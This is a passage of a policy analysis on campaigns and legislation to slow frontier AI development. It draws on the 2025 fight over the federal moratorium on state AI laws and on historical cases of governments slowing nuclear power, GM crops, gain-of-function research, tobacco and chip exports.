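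The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders has also appeared at a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But support from a few employees and one prominent conservative falls far short of a majority. Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat who also worries about AI risk, responded to the bill's release by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a much milder request.

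The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. The day before the sponsors released the bill, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An override is very unlikely, since even many Democrats have shown no sign of supporting a permanent ban.

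Anthropic's preferred federal law is very different, although its chief executive publicly favours a slowdown. In June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" national one, and said the most powerful models should have to undergo independent safety tests (The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026)). In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

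Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

An important difference between the two bills is whether a company can release a model while officials are still assessing it. If a regulator needed three months to work out whether a new model was dangerous, the Sanders-Casar bill would make the company wait that long to release it. Anthropic's draft would let the company release it immediately while the government gathered evidence for a judge. Nobody can reliably predict what the most advanced models will do, so the government would often struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft could therefore stop a model in an emergency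 but would rarely delay one in ordinary circumstances.

A court order is still more than SB 53 provides, and Anthropic may think it is the strongest measure Congress would pass. Anthropic may also prefer a rule that would seldom affect its own products. The draft can't show which motive mattered more.

### A first step or a ceiling

So far, American frontier AI laws have required disclosure or outside checks, and no bill that would clearly slow research has passed. This pattern seems to be only weak evidence for the pessimists' view that an industry will accept rules but not delay, because the three state laws are largely not independent. Hochul took most of the text of New York's law from SB 53, and Illinois copied both earlier laws.

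The bills that would slow research have also hardly been tested. The Sanders-Casar ban and Becker's cap are recent, and legislators have not voted on either. Sanders' bill to halt new data centres went to the Senate's commerce committee in March (U.S. Senate), and Congress has not passed it. Most bills of any kind fail, so it would not be surprising that these have not passed even if legislators had nothing against slowing AI.

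The clauses against dangerous releases in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act are the nearest thing to a test. Both legislatures passed them, but neither clause got past the governor. This supports the optimists' view that legislators will vote for meaningful limits, and also the pessimists' view that an industry can easily defeat such limits at a single stage. Neither clause limited training, so this is only indirect evidence about whether government can slow research.

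The disclosure laws can be read as a first step toward stricter regulation. SB 53 gave California's emergency services office a role in overseeing frontier developers, and Becker's bill would let the same office limit their computing power. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored both bills, and they came to the second with more experience and a working relationship with officials. California went from requiring safety plans to seriously considering a cap on computing power in a little over 14 months. The accidents of 2026 probably explain much of this speed, but without SB 53 the state would have had less to build on.

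On the other reading, the industry has found a level of regulation it can accept and will try to keep every state at that level. The best evidence is that Hochul used California's text to weaken a stricter bill less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, a law its supporters saw as a minimum. Congress could formalize the limit by passing the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says it would turn the present floor into a "federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

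Illinois has already gone beyond California's 2025 law by requiring audits, so if there is a limit on how strict state laws can be, it can rise. But the companies could accept many more audits and reports without delaying the training of their next model. Becker's bill will be a better test because it contains both monthly reports, which the industry might accept, and a cap, which it has far more reason to fight. Becerra could ask legislators to keep the reports and drop the cap, much as Hochul did with New York's ban on dangerous releases. If the cap survives, the emergency services office could still set it so high that no company reaches it.

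## Setting a goal, naming opponents and building a coalition

Becker's bill could become law without the cap, so its supporters need to decide early which specific decision would count as winning. A usable victory condition specifies the text, the body that decides, the date and the number of votes needed.

A campaigner whose goal is to "slow AI" can't tell which officials to call or how many more she needs, and she can describe almost any new law as progress. The table gives a more specific version of the goal for California and an example from Congress.

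| Goal | Text | Who decides | Date | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI | None | Nobody in particular | None | Unknown |
| Cap research computing in California | Becker's bill, with a limit no higher than the largest developers use now | Assembly, Senate and governor | Mid-September 2027, then about a month for the governor | 41 of 80, 21 of 40, and a signature |
| Keep a ban on state AI laws out of the 2025 federal budget bill | An amendment deleting the section on AI | US Senate | Before the final vote on 1 July 2025 | 51 of 100 |

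The California text specifies a level for the cap so that officials can't make it meaningless. With the required vote totals written down, the campaign can work out how many more votes it needs. If 30 Assembly members firmly support the bill, the campaign needs 11 more and can list the 20 or so members who might agree. The date helps the campaign recognise when an offer to keep talking amounts to a refusal.

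A goal can pass this test and still not slow AI research. "Pass an audit law in Illinois by July 2026" names a text, a body and a date, and advocates achieved it, but the law doesn't make any developer wait. Whoever writes the victory condition also has to ask whether the decision would delay a frontier model. A precise goal can also become outdated. After the accidents of 2026, Newsom was willing to pursue measures he had vetoed two years earlier, so a campaign that had stuck to a modest bill would have asked him for too little.

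### Sorting opponents and finding allies

A list of opponents is more useful if it records what each would lose and what each might accept instead. The entries below are guesses about a Californian cap, and a campaign would have to check them against testimony and private meetings.

| Group | What a cap could cost it | What it might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Largest frontier developers | Their next, stronger model | Monthly reports and audits without a cap |
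| A developer whose leaders favour a slowdown | Ground to rivals outside California | A cap that also binds those rivals |
| Companies that build products on frontier models | Better models to build on | A cap that exempts computing for customers |
| Officials worried about China | Part of the American lead | A cap that lapses unless China adopts one |
| The governor | Jobs and tax revenue, if laboratories leave | A later start or a higher limit |

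Some of these concessions would shorten the delay only slightly. One is exempting computing for customers, provided the monthly reports showed that companies were not using the exemption to train models. Replacing the cap with more reports would end most of the opposition, but it would also abandon the goal.

A campaign can ally with groups that want the same decision for different reasons. A counter-coalition is an alliance of such groups, formed to outweigh an organised opponent on that decision. The best-documented example in AI politics is the alliance that defeated the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws.

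### The moratorium in the House and Senate

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed the moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This included laws that states had already passed, as the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* pointed out. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to Sullivan's *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025).

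Putting the moratorium in a budget bill meant it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to provisions that directly concern the budget, and a plain ban on state laws probably did not qualify. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it as a condition on federal money. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funds from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, then insisted that the condition apply only to a new $500 million fund.

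By late June, the Senate text would in principle have let a state keep its AI laws if it refused a share of $500 million. Cruz's committee called the programme optional. Some opponents still described the measure as a ban on every state, which was accurate for the House text but overstated the Senate one.

Those opponents already included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Venture capitalists, technology trade groups, a small-business association and the US Chamber of Commerce were on the other side. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

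Senator Marsha Blackburn's objections were narrower than the governors'. She wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and her own state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a musician's voice. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on both subjects, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center writes that Blackburn had initially supported the moratorium, but news reports at the time describe her as a critic who tried to soften it.

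### Thirty hours

At 9:55 that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis of the new text. They concluded that the exemptions would probably fail. The drafters had listed the protected kinds of law and then, after a comma, added the condition that a law not burden AI disproportionately. Arnold and Bullock thought a court would apply this condition to the whole list. The ELVIS Act would not meet it, because the act applies almost entirely to AI systems. Even if a court read the text differently, companies could still sue, and states would have to defend each law.

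Over 130 organisations concerned with children and consumers made the same point in a letter, arguing that laws written in response to new algorithms burden AI systems "by design". *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements released by the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, shows how varied the opposition was. It includes statements from a dockworkers' union worried about automation, a road safety group worried about self-driving cars, a church's media ministry and a writers' union.

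Conservatives had been campaigning too. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty". He also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from the commerce secretary, the White House's AI adviser and Cruz, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). A group of parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia, had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide.

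On Monday, Blackburn abandoned the deal. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the letter from the 130 groups prompted her reversal, and that she walked away when Cruz would not remove the words about burdens. Cruz had given up five of the ten years and most of the money, but he would not give up that clause, which let companies challenge state laws.

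Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who had already filed an amendment to delete the whole section. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey were also sponsors. The log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) shows that voting began at 4:09 a.m. and that the amendment passed 99 to 1 at 4:24. That was about thirty hours after the legal analysis appeared, so a group that needed a week to study the text would have missed the vote.

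### How close the vote was

The 99 to 1 vote greatly exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to delete his provision. The only senator on the other side was Thom Tillis, a Republican who also opposed the wider budget bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* calls his the "single yes vote", apparently meaning yes to the moratorium, but the Senate log records it as a no to the amendment. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz as saying the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. It also reports that one of his opponents, the head of Common Sense Media, agreed that it had looked likely to survive hours earlier.

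Other votes that night show the margin more clearly. The Democratic side had 47 votes on party-line amendments, and the IAPP describes Democrats as uniformly against the moratorium. Deleting it required 51 votes, so they needed four Republicans. Blackburn and Collins were two. Two unrelated amendments failed 50 to 50 that morning, each with three Republicans in favour, and the attempt to delete the moratorium would have failed the same way with only three.

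Blackburn's change of mind was therefore probably important, but nobody can say which argument caused it, because the letter, the lawyers, the governors, the conservative activists and her own earlier bills all pushed her in the same direction within two days. The case is still good evidence that a mixed coalition can defeat a measure that the House, the Senate leadership, the White House and much of the technology industry supported. Some technology companies also opposed the moratorium.

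### Preemption after the vote

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers tried again that November. This time Trump openly asked Congress to act. Thirty-six attorneys general signed a letter opposing the idea, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), only four fewer than in May. Congress still passed nothing, and the administration turned to measures that needed no vote.

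| Date | Measure | State laws at risk | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Passed the House; the Senate rewrote it |
| June 2025 | Cruz-Blackburn compromise | AI laws in states that took the new money, for five years, with exemptions | Abandoned within about a day |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | Signed |
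| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Laws on developing models, for three years | Succeeded by a narrower bill |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Pending |
| November 2026 | Revision to the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Proposed |

The executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money, a smaller version of the penalty Cruz had first wanted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to abolish state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed statement that existing federal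 rules override parts of laws like Colorado's.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's leaders were already trying to weaken or postpone the law before the executive order.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws, Roll Call reported. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation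 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act was much narrower. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive.

The June draft would almost certainly have overridden the cap on research computing in Becker's bill, because it covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. The FRONTIER Act's three subjects don't obviously include a cap, but they might include the monthly reports needed to enforce one. Under floor preemption, the cap and the reports would probably both stand, unless a court decided that a cap was not "more protective" than the federal law.

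Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad override less likely. The companies that want one can no longer rely on a budget bill that only Republicans support. They would have to offer Democrats something in return, most obviously a national safety law that allows the next model to go ahead.

### Why blockers may be unable to pass a bill

The moratorium's opponents only had to agree that they disliked it to get it deleted. They would have to support the same new rule to pass a limit on frontier research, and most of them joined the opposition for reasons that such a limit does little to address.

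| Opponent of the moratorium | Main concern | What a cap on training would offer |
|---|---|---|
| Children's safety groups | State laws on harm to children online | Little, since existing chatbots would stay on sale |
| Musicians | Laws against AI copies of voices | Little, since existing models can copy voices |
| Republican governors | States' freedom to make their own laws | A use of that freedom if a state adopts the cap; a loss of it if Congress does |
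| Dockworkers' union | Jobs lost to automation | Possibly slower automation |
| Conservative activists | The power of large technology companies | A setback for the companies, but more power for officials |
| AI safety groups | Dangerous models | The delay they want |

Suppose 30 senators oppose a moratorium on state AI laws because they want to protect children, 20 because they support states' rights and 10 because they fear a catastrophe. All 60 vote to delete it. A federal cap on AI training would give the 30 nothing they had asked for and would offend many of the 20, so it might have only 10 firm supporters.

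The campaign could add clauses, such as rules on chatbots for children, to win the others back. Each addition would bring its own opponents, including companies that did not object to a cap. It would also let legislators pass the popular clauses and drop the cap.

Even blocking a measure can use up goodwill that the officials leading the effort need to pass others. According to the IAPP, Blackburn's reversal so annoyed the leaders of both commerce committees that her own bills on children's safety and artists' rights became much less likely to advance.

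Republicans in Congress are also more divided than the vote suggests. The IAPP distinguishes committee chairs who want light rules for industry, members such as Blackburn who put children first, and a group that wanted a moratorium mainly to give Congress time to write national rules. Obernolte and Senator Todd Young belong to the third group, though Young favoured an even shorter moratorium that would end with Trump's term. Young might be an ally for advocates of federal safety tests, even though advocates of state laws had to oppose him in June 2025.

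Blocking the House text was still worth the effort for people who want a slowdown. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and a cap like Becker's would have been unenforceable until 2035.

### A pause or rules for the leading developers

Advocates also disagree about what to ask for. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe should oppose a pause. Leicht was responding to the bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March to halt new data centres.

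He first argues that the present situation is unusually favourable. Frontier models need so much hardware that regulators can find the developers. Several private companies compete, so no government or monopolist controls the technology. Democracies hold most of the supply chain. If the United States paused alone, he expects the money, chips and researchers to move to countries where American voters have no say. A pause would therefore need an enforceable treaty, and one country that refused to sign could become a haven for developers.

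On the politics, Leicht argues that a pause has support on the populist left and right but almost none in the centre. He points out that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Senator Josh Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, made no progress, and he doubts that such an alliance could reach 60 senators. If it did, he expects that people worried about jobs or electricity would have more influence over the details than people worried about extinction. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic ban and leave the treaty for later, an outcome he considers worse than no pause.

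Advocates often reply that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Leicht says this works only if moderates share the extremists' basic aim. In his account, Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data centre bill within hours, one calling it "idiocy", and nobody proposed a gentler version. He also says condemning a pause could become an easy way for politicians to show they are not against technology. He instead proposes starting with transparency laws, then building a closely supervised market for independent auditors, and then using their findings to design narrow rules.

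Part of Leicht's argument is now out of date, because the kind of intermediate proposals he said were missing have since appeared. California's attorney general has sponsored a bill to cap research computing, a gentler way to slow development, and Casar has offered his "skinny" ban on recursive self-improvement. These may fail, and nobody knows whether they would have appeared without the louder demands.

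His first two steps are also well under way in the states. He says little about what should happen if those auditors report that a company can't control its next model. The obvious narrow rule would be to make the company wait. His plan might then also end in a slowdown, though one based on better evidence.

People who favour a pause also reply that asking for less has not reliably reduced opposition. SB 1047 would have required much less than a pause, yet leading developers fought it and the governor vetoed it. But voters strongly prefer mandatory standards to a ban when given the choice, and a campaign for standards can win something in the meantime.

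Leicht's warning about other countries is his strongest point, and it applies most strongly to a long national halt. Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month lead over China, which would limit any unilateral pause. A Californian cap on research computing faces a similar problem, since a laboratory could move to Nevada.

### Extinction, jobs or children

Advocates who agree on a bill may still disagree about how to argue for it. Leading with jobs, children or electricity prices appeals to far more voters than leading with extinction. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, an online essay, argues that leading with these popular issues can make a catastrophe harder to prevent. Its author has since partly changed position.

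Suppose officials worry that people can trick chatbots into explaining how to make a bioweapon, and they pass a law against releasing such models. The companies spend heavily, solve that problem and continue training stronger systems. The advocates then have to explain that the real danger was always something else. The officials may feel misled, an agency now exists to enforce the old rule, and legislators who accepted a short delay for one reason must accept a longer one for another. On this view, passing the first law gains a little time but loses the later law that mattered.

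The essay adds that describing AI as dangerous can make governments want it. An intelligence agency that hears about a model able to break into any computer may decide to build one. The essay recommends telling officials plainly that AI could kill everyone, because they can follow the argument, and proposing rules designed for that risk.

One commenter replied that advocates can promote modest rules while also mentioning extinction. Another argued that flawed rules at least establish AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight, and used invented numbers to compare the two strategies. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that dangerous AI will arrive gradually, with warnings. If modest rules would succeed half the time in that case and never if it arrived suddenly, their overall chance of success is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). They would then be much more likely to succeed than demanding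 the full solution at once, which is assumed to have a 5 per cent chance in either case.

With those figures, modest rules remain the better choice unless the chance of a gradual arrival is below 10 per cent. So the conclusion depends less on how AI will develop than on the assumption that candour works only 5 per cent of the time. ControlAI's experience in Britain suggests that officials will listen to a warning about extinction. It doesn't suggest that they would vote for a cap, so it doesn't show that 5 per cent is too low.

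The campaign against the moratorium is a good example of the other approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI safety, told senators that the compromise would leave children's safety laws and even the ELVIS Act exposed. This was true and addressed what Blackburn cared about. Fear of what advanced AI might become was less prominent in the public debate, although Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

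This worked partly because the campaign was trying to remove text, and that text was the same whatever persuaded a senator to vote for the amendment. When a campaign is trying to pass a law, the reasons people give for it affect what they write. A legislator who supports a cap to protect jobs will reasonably suggest an exemption for research that doesn't threaten any, and an advocate who never mentioned loss of control will struggle to explain why that exemption would be dangerous. Advocates can still open a conversation with jobs or children, as long as they believe what they say and explain their other concerns before anyone drafts the law.

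### Joining the opposition to data centres

Many people object to data centres near their homes, and they are organised and often successful, which makes them tempting allies. They include both Republicans and Democrats, so working with them could help keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

Residents' demands are easier to meet, however. A company can pay for its own electricity, use less water or choose a site in another county, which may satisfy the residents even though the training run takes place elsewhere. Leicht also expects moderates who borrow from a broad movement against AI to adopt its popular message about jobs and ignore catastrophic risk. The campaign may also needlessly turn construction workers who expect jobs at the site into opponents.

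Campaigning separately also has drawbacks. A campaign that asks only for limits on training has few voters behind it and may look indifferent to people whose bills are rising. The people who defeated the moratorium agreed on one amendment and one vote without first settling their differences.

A safety group could take the same approach with residents who want a statewide pause on new sites. Before joining them, it could ask what they would accept from the companies. If they would settle for cheaper electricity, the alliance may end once the companies offer it, and the group should not count those residents as supporters of a cap. If they also want a public limit on how much computing power a developer can assemble, the two groups could write that limit into the bill before campaigning and agree not to support a version without it.

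## Technologies that governments have slowed

Grace lists slowed technologies in direct reply to some pessimists, who think no government can hold back a useful and profitable technology. But the list doesn't show how much of each delay came from government, or what the companies did next.

### American nuclear power

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. The actual number peaked at 112 in 1990. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they later cancelled all 41 they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

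Regulation made nuclear reactors slower and more expensive to build. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh each plant's environmental effects. Local opponents could contest a plant before construction and again before it opened. Regulators also changed safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Plants begun in the late 1960s often took about six years to build, while many that opened in the 1980s took more than ten. Delay itself raised costs because utilities borrowed to build. At 12 per cent interest, a debt of $1 billion grows to about $1.76 billion in five years.

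However, reactor orders collapsed well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the industry's decline. After the 1973 oil shock, electricity demand grew less than half as fast as before, and utilities cancelled coal plants too. France went through the same shock but built more than 50 reactors, with a state-owned utility and a government committed to nuclear power. The comparison suggests that American rules and institutions mattered a good deal, but it can't separate the effect of licensing from that of private finance.

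Utilities, reactor manufacturers and construction unions opposed many of the restrictions on nuclear power, usually with support from federal officials, but they lost some of the clearest fights to states and counties. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Federal law reserves reactor safety for federal regulators, but the Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1983 because the state had given economic reasons for it. On Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never operated commercially because the county and state refused to take part in evacuation planning.

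The utilities adapted by burning more coal and gas and by getting more electricity out of the reactors they already had. An AI developer facing a halt on new data centres could similarly use its existing chips more efficiently.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union authorised no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Several governments had said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. When approvals resumed, they were mostly for imports. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one more modified crop for cultivation, a potato for industrial starch, and its developer, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe in 2012. The one modified maize that European farmers still grow covers around 1 per cent of the EU's maize land, mostly in Spain. In the United States, more than 90 per cent of maize is genetically modified.

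Seed companies and the American government opposed Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. The United States won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2006 over delays in approving them, but the ruling changed little on European farms. Officials were responding to shoppers who had just lived through the mad cow crisis and no longer trusted assurances about food safety. Supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own brands. Most of the early crops benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing them.

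The industry moved its work elsewhere, with BASF shifting the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to North Carolina and seed companies concentrating on crops for the Americas. European livestock farmers kept importing modified soya for feed. The EU greatly slowed the technology within its borders, but farmers elsewhere planted nearly 200 million hectares of modified crops. The European rules would have offered little protection if the worry had been that one modified plant anywhere could end civilisation.

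### The pause on gain-of-function funding

In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers to pause experiments already funded. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two laboratories made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Officials acted after several accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax.

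The pause initially affected 21 projects. Agencies could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health let ten of the 21 continue. The pause didn't cover research funded privately or by other governments. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals case by case. Officials later approved funding for two of the bird flu projects that the pause had stopped.

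The main opponents were virologists, who said the definition was too broad and would delay work on vaccines. They had expertise but little money, and they still won exemptions. This suggests that an industry could easily do the same, especially since every AI developer could describe its next model as urgent for national security. But officials also halted some of the most prestigious work in a scientific field within months of an accident, without waiting for a new law. The first pause eventually ended, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

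### How the tobacco companies lost

Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995, and in bars three years later. In between, the tobacco companies did almost everything the theory of concentrated interests predicts. They paid for research that cast doubt on the danger, gave money to politicians and hired well-connected lobbyists. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped states from requiring stronger ones.

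In the 1980s, evidence accumulated that secondhand smoke was harmful. This changed the politics of smoking by giving non-smokers, who were most of the adult population, a personal reason to want restrictions. Campaigners won many of their first victories in city and county councils, where tobacco companies had less influence. The companies responded by asking state legislatures to override the local rules, and many legislatures did. State attorneys general then sued the companies for the cost of treating smokers. Internal documents showed that executives had known about the dangers, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

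About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11 per cent did by 2023. Smoke-free laws contributed to the decline, as did taxes, advertising limits and changing attitudes. Tobacco companies adapted by raising prices, selling more abroad and developing other nicotine products. Philip Morris even supported the 2009 law that gave a federal agency power to regulate cigarettes. Its rivals thought the law would protect its market lead.

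The campaign against smoking is the best evidence that a rich, united industry can lose. It is much weaker evidence that governments can slow a technology, because cigarettes stayed on sale and nobody had to prevent the invention of better ones. The smoke-free workplace bill in the New Hampshire experiment also came decades into the campaign, when most legislators already knew that smoking was dangerous.

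### Chip controls and Chinese laboratories

Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. Chinese developers also rented chips in other countries, which the export rules did not prevent.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the renting of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The limit, which applies to one data centre or several linked ones, is 12 million units of total processing performance,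 a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need one, because officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China.

An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, and about a year to reach the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders-Casar bill would apply. A Chinese company could stay below the limit at each of several data centres, but it would have to link them to train one model, and the rule would then count them together.

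The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, who said that it releases a major model about every six months. They said it expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its schedule for a release, and the new rule could push that release into 2027. One source partly blamed the missed schedule on American companies' efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

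These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Moonshot has a reason to make the rule sound damaging if it hopes for a reversal. The longer gap also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences and smaller rentals. Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it said could match models three or four times as large. If Chinese developers keep making such gains, the delay will be shorter than expected from the loss of chips alone.

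The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A control that slows Moonshot could therefore leave more computing power for OpenAI. It would delay Chinese models without delaying the world's most capable model.

### How Nvidia lost the argument

Nvidia strongly influenced chip policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to loosen controls on sales to China. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel also helped run a nearly $10.5 million campaign, through a trade association, to protect the industry's sales there. In May 2025 the administration had announced that it would not enforce worldwide chip controls written by President Biden's officials. Sources told Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that Trump approved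 new curbs on chip sales three times and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled them.

The position changed within weeks in autumn 2026. Huang resigned after reports that he had a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) notes that NPR had not verified the claims, and that the administration had resisted further rules on remote access before the scandal. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* adds that the resignation heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the announcement from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that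 the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The officials who wanted the rule had apparently bypassed the department that Nvidia had lobbied most successfully.

According to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, Huang was soon back in charge of Nvidia after Trump vouched for him, but members of both parties kept demanding tighter limits. In July, members of Congress had already moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation. By early December, the last committee chair needed to approve them had agreed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the measures would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months but still allow sales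 of the previous generation case by case. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

This is a clear case of government restricting the richest company in the AI industry against its wishes. It also fits the CAIP director's advice to have a measure ready for a crisis, since people had been proposing limits on remote access for years. But Nvidia had unusually few allies. Most American voters don't mind if a Chinese company gets fewer chips, and some AI developers, including Anthropic, favour export controls, which hold back their competitors. A cap on American training would have neither advantage.

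### What the data centre votes stop

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Gage names the exception as Harwood, North Dakota. About half the measures were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes several types:

| Type of measure | Example | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
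| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio | Any data centre in the town |
| Ban above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Large data centres in the town |
| Moratorium | Some Illinois communities | New large sites until it ends |
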